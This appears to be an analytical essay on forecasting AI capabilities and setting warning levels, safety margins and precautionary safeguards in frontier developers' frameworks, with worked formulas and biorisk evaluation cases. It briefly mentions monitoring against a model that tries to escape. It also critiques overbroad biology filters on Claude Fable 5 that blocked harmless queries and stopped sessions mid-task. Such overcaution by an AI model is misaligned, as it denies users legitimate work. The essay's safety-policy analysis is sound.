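METR's chart marks each model's central estimate with a dot. Lee pointed out in April 2026 that readers of METR's website had to hover over the dot for Claude Opus 4.6 to see the interval of 5 to 66 hours. Many readers probably never took in the interval, since hovering helped little in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues.

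The public reacted mostly to the point estimate. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), a Sky News report from February, described the mood after the Opus 4.6 result as going "from feverish to panicked". It also said that AI was getting twice as good every seven months, but the doubling was in the length of the tasks. If a model's time horizon doubles and its slope is 0.6, its success rate on tasks at the old horizon rises only from 50% to about 60%.

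METR's staff tried to correct the impression. Joel Becker told Sky News that they were "increasingly nervous" about their measurements and that the wide interval was "real uncertainty". Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, then 14.5 hours, to about eight or 20 hours. David Rein, a METR researcher, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In a January note for METR (2026), Kwa had already said of the interval for Opus 4.5 that "we mean those error bars", and wrote of having no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Kwa advised relying on the long-run trend rather than the exact figure for any model.

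When METR published its interval for Opus 4.5, which ran up to 20 hours 25 minutes, it added that the high upper limit came from a shortage of long tasks and did not reflect the model's actual abilities. METR could have published a second, narrower interval, labelled as its staff's judgement. Readers would then have known both what the test had established and what the people who ran it believed.

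Readers can also read too much into a wide interval. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, about twice that for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, but its lower limit of 5.3 hours was below GPT-5.2's estimate. The interval therefore allows for a slowdown but does not make one as probable as an acceleration. The Sky News report went too far in concluding that progress might be speeding up but "could just as easily be slowing down". Comparisons between models are also more certain than their separate intervals suggest.

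Narrower error bars would not prevent some misreadings of METR's time-horizon chart. METR's results page explains that a time horizon is not how long an AI can work by itself, and that an eight-hour horizon would not allow AI to automate every job. The article in The Star called the chart a "Rorschach test" because optimists, people worried about AI safety and company executives all found support in it for what they already believed.

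A New York Times article reported that METR's researchers were not ready to rule out an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever better successors. When the reporter asked for the chance that one would start in 2026, their answers ranged from less than 1% to around 10%. A developer that prepares only for events with at least a 10% chance would act on the highest answer but not the lowest, although "not ready to rule out" describes both.

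In its November 2026 update, METR used verbal grades for work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The grades show progress even though the number of useful designs is still zero. But nobody knows whether the steps between grades are equal, so forecasters cannot extrapolate from them as they can from a time horizon. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

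### Planning with the whole distribution

Ord argues that people should plan with "broad timelines", meaning a wide probability distribution over when AI will transform the world. One reason is that well-informed people disagree, so anyone who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that equally informed people with other views are almost certainly wrong. Ord also points out that forecasters known for predicting early dates often have broad distributions.

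In the distribution that Forethought published in 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but the chance of its arriving by then was only 27%. The median was 2030, four years after the publication year, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord says most people who hear "four years" understand something like three to five years. A policymaker who understood the whole distribution might say that Kokotajlo had no idea when such AI would arrive. Ord thinks that summary gives the forecast too little credit but is still better than "four years".

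Ord divides the same distribution by US presidential terms, which shows what a plan based on the median would miss:

| When such AI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% |
| Next term | 35% |
| The term after that | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

A three-year security project started in early 2026 would finish about a year before the median forecast of 2030, but the full distribution gives a 28% chance that it would finish too late. A developer who knew this might still go ahead, but would have a reason to start with the parts that are useful early.

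A full distribution can also justify slow projects. Ord, whose median is 2038, gives a 20% chance that transformative AI will arrive within five years. A project that takes five years to produce results therefore keeps about 80% of its expected value, even if it would be worthless once transformative AI arrives. Ord thinks people working on AI risk may neglect such projects, while governments do too little to prepare for early arrival.

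Whether a developer needs the whole distribution depends on the decision. To judge whether one safeguard will be ready in time, it needs only the probability that the capability will arrive before the safeguard does. Dividing money between projects that take one, three and ten years requires the rest of the distribution too. Ord's 80% interval, from three years to 100, would hardly help a developer schedule next year's tests.

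A broad distribution can also become outdated quickly. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Earlier in the year, Kokotajlo had given 27% by 2028. A plan based on the earlier distribution would have needed revision within months.

### A vague forecast rewritten

Suppose a developer's research team writes, "AI will probably be able to handle month-long software projects fairly soon." Nobody could say afterwards whether this was right, and a security team could not plan with it. Using the figures from November 2026 that Faisal reports, a horizon of about 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the team could write this instead:

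> We estimate an 80% probability that, by 31 December 2027, at least one publicly available AI model will succeed half the time on self-contained software tasks that a program can check and that take a skilled newcomer to the project 167 working hours. Our median date for this is July 2027. Our confidence in the evidence is low to medium because the starting figures come from press reports of one evaluator's tests. We are most unsure whether the time horizon will keep doubling every 3.6 months. After 31 May 2027, we will revise the probability to about 35% if the longest measured horizon is below 75 hours, 85% if it is between 75 and 135 hours, and 95% if it is higher. If nobody has published a suitable test by the deadline, we will not score the forecast.

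The dates are extrapolated from the trend. Going from 40 to 167 hours takes 2.1 doublings, or about seven and a half months at the reported rate. At METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, the same increase would take until February 2028, just after the deadline. The 80% therefore mostly reflects a judgement that there is about a one in five chance of growth falling back to that rate or lower.

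The figures for May come from the same two rates. A horizon that doubled every seven months would reach 75 hours by then, and one that doubled every 3.6 months would reach about 135 hours. The revised probabilities, weighted by the chance of each result, must also average to the original one. If the team gives the three results chances of 20%, 30% and 50%, the average is 0.2 × 35% + 0.3 × 85% + 0.5 × 95%, or 80%. If the average were 90%, the team would already have reason to raise its forecast.

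## Safety margins, warning levels and test schedules

Few safety frameworks contain a forecast as explicit as the research team's. Developers mostly handle uncertainty with rules about how often to test their models and how early to react. A warning level is a test result set below a capability threshold, so that developers start preparing before a model reaches the threshold. The distance between the two is the safety margin, which has to allow for errors in the test and for progress before the next test.

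### A worked margin

Suppose a developer sets a threshold at a time horizon of eight hours and tests its best model every six months. If today's model is just below the warning level, nobody may look again for six months. Over that time the horizon grows 1.8-fold if it doubles every seven months, METR's original rate, and 3.2-fold at the 3.6-month rate reported in November 2026. The true horizon may also be twice the measured one. To allow for both, the developer needs

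warning level = threshold ÷ (error factor × 2^(months between tests ÷ doubling time))

At the slower rate, this is 8 ÷ (2 × 1.8), or 2.2 hours, about a quarter of the threshold. At the faster rate, it is 8 ÷ (2 × 3.2), or 1.3 hours, about a sixth.

The formula assumes that the safeguards are ready on the day a model reaches the warning level. If they take time to build, that time has to be added to the months between tests:

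| Months between tests | Months to build the safeguard | Warning level, doubling every 7 months | Warning level, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 6 | 0 | 2.2 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 6 | 6 | 1.2 hours | 24 minutes |
| 6 | 12 | 40 minutes | 8 minutes |

The time needed to build a safeguard matters more here than the test schedule. Eight minutes is only about twice GPT-4's horizon in 2023, so a developer facing fast growth has to use a forecast, rather than wait for a test result, to decide when to start building a safeguard that takes a year.

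A wrong growth rate can also make the margin too small. Suppose the developer chose the 2.2-hour level because it expected the horizon to double every seven months, but it doubles every 3.6 months. If a model is measured just below that level but its true horizon is twice as long, the horizon would reach eight hours in about three months, and the developer would not find out until almost three months after that. If instead growth is slow, the measurement is accurate and the developer chose the 1.3-hour level, the warning comes about 19 months before the threshold, which is harmless if preparation takes few resources.

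### Errors the margin misses

A factor of 2 roughly covers one source of error, METR's choice of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top of METR's 95% interval was 5.5 times the central estimate. Using 5.5 instead of 2 in the formula lowers the warning level for six-monthly tests and fast growth from 1.3 hours to 27 minutes.

The elicitation gap can use up the whole safety margin, because a modest gain from better tools can almost double a model's time horizon, and someone may find those tools after the developer has finished testing. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) left a margin for customers who modify a model and thieves who improve a stolen one, but called estimating these effects "very difficult given the state of research today".

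A safety margin calculated from a test can't correct for the test measuring the wrong thing. For example, an attacker who can keep trying can attempt much longer tasks than the 50% horizon suggests. The eight-hour threshold may also be in the wrong place, since nobody has shown that hacking ability becomes dangerous at that point.

Gradual acceleration makes little difference over six months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the horizon would grow 3.3-fold between tests instead of 3.2-fold. A sudden jump would be much worse. If a new training method made horizons ten times as long, a model just below the warning level would pass the threshold even if the developer had measured its horizon perfectly.

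### Anthropic's fourfold rule

Anthropic used to schedule tests mainly by progress and partly by the calendar. It measured progress in effective compute. A K-fold increase in effective compute means that performance improved as much as it would have if the developer had trained the earlier model with K times as much computing power.

Under version 2.2, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last model assessed this way, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted these improvements in months because it had no good way to measure how much they added. It planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the first stage of training, so the measure could miss gains from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

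A trigger tied to progress brings tests forward when progress speeds up. If computing power for training grows fivefold a year and better algorithms are worth another threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a test triggered by fourfold growth is due after about six months. If the contribution from algorithms rose to tenfold, the test would be due after about four months. Anthropic hoped to finish each assessment within about a month, but a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by 21% in that time.

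In the assessment, staff mapped the ways people could misuse the model, tested it, and tried to draw out as much ability as a realistic attacker could. They also informally forecast how far the results would rise with more training and better elicitation before the next round. They then had to make an affirmative case that the model was far enough below the threshold. If they couldn't, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold, even without evidence that it had. Anthropic has since called this situation a "zone of ambiguity". If a model was only just below the threshold, the executive responsible for the policy could allow less than a fourfold increase before stronger safeguards were in place.

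For AI research, the policy included something close to a warning level, which was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take people two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have stronger protection against theft in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached that level. Two hours and eight hours are two doublings apart, which is 14 months at METR's original rate and about seven at the recent one. Staff who read the range differently could have disagreed by months about when a model had reached the level.

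The first version of the policy, from September 2023, set a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute. With a test at every fourfold increase, that left a factor of 1.5 for error. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". In its version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but thought that numerical predictions might become necessary later. The October 2024 revision also lengthened the calendar interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often rather than well.

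Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It dropped the fourfold trigger, the forecasting step and the fixed lists of controls for future safeguards. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. It adds a discussion when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significant extra risk. The policy still has capability thresholds, but Anthropic says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed them. By 26 May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times, to version 3.3.

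Dropping the sixfold buffer was reasonable because Anthropic couldn't measure it, and the company explained its decision. Stelling and colleagues warn that without such explanations, outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has adapted a commitment or weakened it. Dropping the forecasting step seems harder to defend, because it required only informal estimates, and without an estimate nobody can judge whether the interval between reports is short enough. At the recent rate, horizons grow 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six.

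### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

The reasoning in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) comes closest to the worked margin. For each of its main thresholds, called critical capability levels, the company sets alert thresholds designed to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up so much that the "safety buffer" is no longer adequate, staff may test more often or move the alert thresholds. The framework doesn't give the size of the buffer.

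Google DeepMind doesn't set a fixed interval between tests. It makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and reassesses a later version only if that version is materially more capable and the gain could undermine the case for accepting the risk. The time between full assessments therefore depends on the release schedule and on how staff judge smaller tests.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff estimate how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response. If they find the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant, they may update the alert threshold. This makes sense when a test has turned out to be too easy. But outsiders can't tell whether the change was justified or just convenient unless the developer publishes the old and new thresholds and the evidence.

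The April version also introduced tracked capability levels, which are lower than the critical ones and cover some of the same risks. A model at a tracked level already poses a significant risk and needs proportionate safeguards, whereas one at an alert threshold may not pose much risk yet.

Google DeepMind also has a good reason to leave a smaller margin for elicitation in some areas than in others. Attackers may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than the developer's testers did, so tests for misuse need to be conservative. For AI research, the company doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than it does, so it can use its own researchers' experience as evidence of what its models can do.

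### OpenAI's two levels and the European code

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two capability levels. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a High model, and during development as well for a Critical model. Reaching High is a rough warning that Critical may follow, but OpenAI doesn't state how far apart the two levels are. The 2025 post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified its response to Critical, so staff couldn't tell from the warning what to prepare.

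Under the separate framework that OpenAI wrote to meet the European code and California law, staff are to include "appropriate safety margins" when they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The framework does not specify the size of these margins, but it gives the example that OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. The size of such a margin depends on the quality of the tests. A developer with poor tests will sooner reach the point where it cannot rule out a crossing and has to add safeguards, which gives it a reason to improve its tests.

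Developers that sign the European code already have to estimate when they will exceed their current risk tier, and they could use that estimate to set the size of these margins. If a developer's 10th percentile for that date is eight months away and it tests every six months, the chance that a model exceeds the tier before the next test is below 10%. If new evidence moves the 10th percentile to four months, the developer has to test sooner to keep that chance below 10%.

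To use this rule, a developer would first have to decide that 10% is the most it will accept. Stelling and colleagues rated twelve developers' frameworks on how well they define the risk the developer will tolerate, and all scored below 25%.

### A proposal for common thresholds

In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyberattacks and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview did better on the same simulated attack, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the result did not trigger anything under it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use this case to argue for minimum thresholds that apply to every developer. For misuse, they start from expected harm. For each kind of attack,

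expected harm per year = attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They add up the kinds of attack, subtract the harm that would happen without AI, and multiply by an exposure factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through a paid interface, less for restricted access, and possibly more if anyone can download the model. Only some of the inputs rest on data:

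| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Yearly harm from cybercrime without AI | Estimated from surveys and security spending: $500 billion (90% interval $100 billion to $1 trillion) |
| Whether a model can complete a long attack | Measured on a simulated company network, in an attack of 32 steps |
| How attempts and harm divide among kinds of attack | Assumed, then adjusted to add up to $500 billion |
| How many attempts AI adds | Assumed |
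| How far restricted access reduces harm | Assumed |

With these inputs, public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. Anterola and colleagues compare this with $1 billion, a figure taken from California's law, which applies it to a single incident rather than a yearly total. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, restrictions would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

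The conclusion about public access holds even if some of the inputs are badly wrong. The calculation ignores the help AI gives defenders. If that help cancelled all the added harm from common attacks such as phishing, about $18 billion of added harm would remain. If the baseline were also $100 billion instead of $500 billion, the remaining harm would still be $3.7 billion. The conclusion about restricted access is much weaker because it depends on exposure factors for which nobody has data. Anterola and colleagues also used a single value for each input, so the result has no interval showing how the errors combine.

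Their lowest proposed threshold, which doesn't depend on the dollar figures, would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the whole 32-step attack within a fixed amount of text. The lower end of an exact confidence interval for the success rate must also be above zero. This condition is meant to keep one lucky run from triggering the threshold, but it adds no protection because a single success always meets it. With one success in ten tries, the lower end is 0.25%.

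Ten failed attempts are too few to show that a model's success rate is below 5%. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, and a developer would need 59 straight failures to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless list Opus 4.6 as below 5% after it failed all ten of its attempts in the simulation.

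The average number of steps completed would have given an earlier warning than full completion of the 32-step attack. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never finished the attack, and Mythos Preview, released in April, finished it in six of ten tries. The average rose more steadily, from 11 steps for Opus 4.5 to 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for Mythos Preview. If each step succeeded independently, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 98% would raise the chance of completing all 32 from 3% to 52%. A developer could therefore set its threshold at full completion and its warning level at an average of, say, 16 steps.

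For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues set out the same formula but don't produce a number. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Existing tests mostly measure the stages where information is the obstacle. Several later stages depend on physical work and hands-on skill, and researchers have no agreed way to test how much AI helps with them. If the chances at just two stages could each be anywhere from 1% to 50%, the overall chance of success could vary 2,500-fold. Estimates of the attempts per year and the harm per successful attack are also missing.

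OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that would bind several developers, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary published on 1 December. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before going further. One measure of progress would be perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. The proposal does not specify the first threshold.

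### Do if-then commitments make forecasting unnecessary?

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, describe evaluations as "tripwires rather than forecasts" when a developer has promised to respond whenever a model crosses a threshold, although they think such commitments still depend partly on prediction. The developer can do without a predicted date only if it will detect the crossing when it happens and can have the safeguards ready at once. OpenAI's experience with its model Astra in August 2026 tests both conditions.

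OpenAI needed a few days of evaluations and then several weeks of confirmation to establish that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level. It had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It confirmed that Astra was Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Astra was already in use inside the company when the first results came in, so OpenAI detected the ability after the model had acquired it. More frequent tests would shorten that delay, but to choose a sensible frequency, a developer needs some idea of how fast its models are improving.

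The second premise held up less well, because the safeguards clearly weren't ready at once. OpenAI had already begun to tighten security after a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it paused any work on Astra that fell short of the new requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs that staff had not yet moved to more secure systems. The incident and the Astra results both contributed to these delays, so the threshold can't account for all of them.

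The commitment did make a difference because OpenAI stopped work it could not yet secure. An if-then commitment can replace a forecast if the developer is willing to stop for as long as the safeguards take to build. If a safeguard takes a year to build, a developer with no forecast might have to stop for a year, while one that forecast the crossing nine months in advance would have to stop for three months.

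A developer needs forecasts more when its promise to stop is weaker. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind said that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would put deployment or development on hold or add other measures. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of comparably capable models until its security was good enough. In version 3.0, it promises delay mainly when it is clearly ahead or when its competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. Even if that is right, Anthropic now needs early warning more than it did when its policy required forecasts.

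Setting thresholds also requires foreseeing which abilities will be dangerous. In 2025, Anthropic listed cyberattacks as a capability that might need stronger safeguards but put off setting a threshold, and it still had none for cyberattacks when Mythos Preview arrived.

### Preparing without a date

Mengesha and colleagues propose that governments plan around what they need to be able to do in a crisis instead of when it will come. Defence and emergency planners already use this approach, called capability-based planning. A "capability" here is something a government can do, such as shutting down a rented data centre, not an ability of an AI model. The UK had planned around the most likely scenario, a flu pandemic, which was at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020. This left it badly prepared for the similar threat of COVID-19, because the preparations didn't account for people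 without symptoms spreading the disease.

The method starts with four classes of threat: AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. In each class, planners write eight scenarios that differ as much as possible, without estimating how likely they are. Raters judge whether each government capability would apply to a scenario, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects. Finally, the government picks a rule for setting priorities, such as favouring capabilities that help in the most scenarios without backfiring.

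In a pilot, the ability to mobilise institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. In most cases, raters thought a government could not use a capability in time unless it had prepared beforehand. Mengesha and colleagues treat these results as tentative because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, with at most two people rating each one.

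Developers could borrow the idea, although the proposal isn't addressed to them. The isolated computing environments and wider monitoring that OpenAI built in August 2026 would have been useful against the Hugging Face incident, misuse of Astra by insiders, and a future model that tried to escape. A developer can see that it should build both safeguards without knowing which of these threats will come first.

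OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it covers. Because of this extra computing, a developer still needs forecast dates to decide when to switch such a system on for every model, but it could build and test the system early without relying on the forecast.

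## Acting when a dangerous capability cannot be ruled out

A developer that has built its safeguards early still has to decide whether a particular model needs them. After testing, the developer can classify the model as below the capability threshold, above it, or undetermined because the evidence establishes neither.

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, its published account of the model's tests and risks, divides the tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. A model that fails a rule-out test lacks something the dangerous capability requires, so the developer can place it below the threshold. A rule-in test requires reliable success at something close to the dangerous task, and usually involves comparing people who work with and without the model. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests because rule-in tests are much harder to run. On two long virology exercises, a score below 50%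 counted as ruling the capability out, a score above 80% counted as ruling it in, and anything between called for more evaluation.

Developers often can't determine whether a model poses a serious biological risk, because models now pass the quick tests. Experts average 22.1% on one set of virology questions with images, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Claude 4, already scored higher. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) explains that the knowledge in multiple-choice questions is necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm, so passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous. To show that, a developer would have to find out whether novices could do the laboratory work with the model's help, but it can't ask volunteers to build a weapon. Anthropic was also unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theory.

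### Three decisions in 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters against misuse and stronger protection against theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the reason: "we could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". The threshold for requiring that standard was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

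The most informative test was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had decided that an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable and that five times would add significant risk. Opus 4's result was below both limits, but Anthropic considered it too close to the lower one, which was reasonable with such small groups. Anthropic gives a margin of 13 percentage points for each average. If that is the spread among participants and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.7 times.

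The trial could not have put any model above the upper limit. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. That would be a gain of 75 percentage points, which is also below Anthropic's alternative limit of 80.

The other results were mixed. Opus 4 scored 83% on one virology exercise and 72% on the other. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below the limit of 27 and one fewer than its predecessor. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 also scored between 50% and 80% on both virology exercises, yet Anthropic judged it to be below the threshold, so the verdicts depended on how staff weighed all the tests together.

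Before the launch, Anthropic had decided to use the safeguards on its next top model even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before the policy required them, and it expected to need practice running them. It said it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI wrote that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". It treated the model as High, the level at which its framework requires safeguards before release. An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without those safeguards.

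OpenAI's evidence was mixed too. ChatGPT Agent did no better than earlier models on 350 virology questions. It was the best model at correcting faulty laboratory protocols but fell short of the median PhD scientist. Of ten questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, it answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but it made errors that could set a semi-experienced attacker back by months.

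AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* concluded that the model performed similarly to o3, which raises the question of why only the newer model needed the safeguards. OpenAI answered that its earlier models were already close to the High threshold, and that small improvements can together push a model over it. This is a good reason to compare each model with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor. Five successive improvements of 8% compound to 47%, even if each is too small for a noisy test to detect. OpenAI used almost the same precautionary wording for GPT-5.

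Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August 2025. Google judged that it had enough knowledge to reach the early alert threshold, but wrote that "further study is required" to decide whether the model had reached the critical level, at which it could substantially help a poorly resourced attacker trying to cause mass casualties. Deep Think scored higher than earlier models on every multiple-choice benchmark Google reported, and its written answers were often more detailed and sometimes more accurate. Google added safeguards, including monitoring for misuse, and noted that a real attack would need restricted materials and specialised skills.

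Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that in all three cases the companies could neither prove nor rule out that their models posed the risks.

### The verdicts of late 2026

Anthropic now assesses two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers helping better-resourced groups develop new ones. Over 2026, its uncertainty shifted from CB-1 to CB-2.

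In June, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use the model for weapons. It judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In July, Anthropic used the same "treat" wording for Claude Opus 5.

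By September, Anthropic had dropped that word and judged that Mythos 5.1 has CB-1 capabilities. It placed the model below CB-2 "with some uncertainty" and kept the same biological safeguards on the public version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for new weapons, so the June and September verdicts on CB-2 can't be compared without checking the definition behind each.

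The November verdict again placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence, which came from an exercise in which teams used the model on two difficult scientific scenarios. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Most participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but wanted to know what higher number would have changed it, and doubted that the method would detect a dangerous model in advance.

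### The precautionary argument

The case for adding safeguards to an undetermined model has three premises:

1. If the model has the capability, the harm could be catastrophic.
2. The available evidence cannot exclude that the model has it.
3. The safeguards cost less than the harm they can be expected to prevent.

If all three are true, the developer should add the safeguards now and continue testing. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for doing this without definitive evidence.

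Few people dispute that a successful biological attack could be catastrophic, but that doesn't make one likely. All the participants in Anthropic's planning trial made critical errors, and a real attacker would also have to carry out the plan. The Stack, a technology news site, wrote that a close reading of the Claude 4 results showed low risk, and that a cynic could suspect the warnings were useful marketing. A developer can answer these points only by estimating the probability of harm. It should also count only the harm its own model would add, because safeguards prevent little if an attacker can switch to an equally capable model without them.

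Evidence can't exclude danger for almost any capable model, because no small trial can rule out a rare success. A developer that relies on this premise alone cannot say when to remove a safeguard, or why it should not add a stricter one. Anthropic's offer to remove the Opus 4 safeguards if the model proved to be below the threshold was sensible in principle, but once a model passes all the quick tests, nobody can prove that without more extensive testing. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether Anthropic's evaluations supported its decision. The evaluations did support a verdict of undetermined, but to decide what to do, the developer also needs a probability at which it would act, ideally chosen before it sees the results.

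The argument's biggest practical problem so far has been the burden that safeguards impose. Anthropic's filters are smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic expected them to need only moderate extra computing power and to affect a narrow range of traffic. Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, launched in June 2026 with much broader filters. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model.

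*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had blocked almost all biology queries, knowing this would cause many false alarms. Some users' sessions stopped mid-task. In August, after several weeks of rewriting its filter rules, Anthropic cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. Fable 5 could then answer more questions about symptoms and laboratory results, but it still blocked work in areas such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons.

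False alarms are hard to avoid when dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one biology request in a million is dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of dangerous requests but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. It will block about 10,500 harmless requests for every dangerous one it stops. Developers can reduce false alarms by exempting users they have vetted. Anthropic did this for trusted organisations in 2025, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical researchers to apply for the less restricted version. Vetting helps established laboratories more than it helps students or independent researchers.

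### When the argument goes through

A safeguard is worth its cost if

q × a × s × H > C

where q is the probability that the model has the capability, a is the yearly chance of a catastrophe if it does and has no safeguard, s is the share of that risk the safeguard removes, H is the harm from a catastrophe and C is the safeguard's yearly cost, including the cost to legitimate users.

The figures below are invented to show how the formula works. They assume that a is 0.1%, that a narrow filter removes 50% of the risk and costs $50 million a year, and that a broad filter removes 60% and costs $500 million a year.

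| Filter | Chance the model has the capability | Harm from a catastrophe | Expected harm prevented per year | Cost per year | Worth its cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 20% | $1 trillion | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Narrow | 1% | $1 trillion | $5 million | $50 million | No |
| Narrow | 1% | $20 trillion | $100 million | $50 million | Yes |
| Broad | 20% | $1 trillion | $120 million | $500 million | No |
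| Broad | 90% | $1 trillion | $540 million | $500 million | Yes, compared with no filter |

With $1 trillion at stake, the narrow filter is worth its cost once the chance that the model has the capability exceeds 10%, and the broad filter once it exceeds about 83%. "Cannot be ruled out" could describe a chance of 1% or 50%, so a developer cannot tell from the phrase alone whether either filter is justified.

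Even at 90%, the broad filter is the wrong choice if the narrow one is available, because it prevents only $90 million more harm a year and costs $450 million more. A stricter filter has to prevent enough additional harm to justify its additional cost, so the precautionary argument can support filters on Fable 5 without supporting the ones it had at launch. Whether the August change was right depends on how much it reduced protection, which the 85% figure does not measure.

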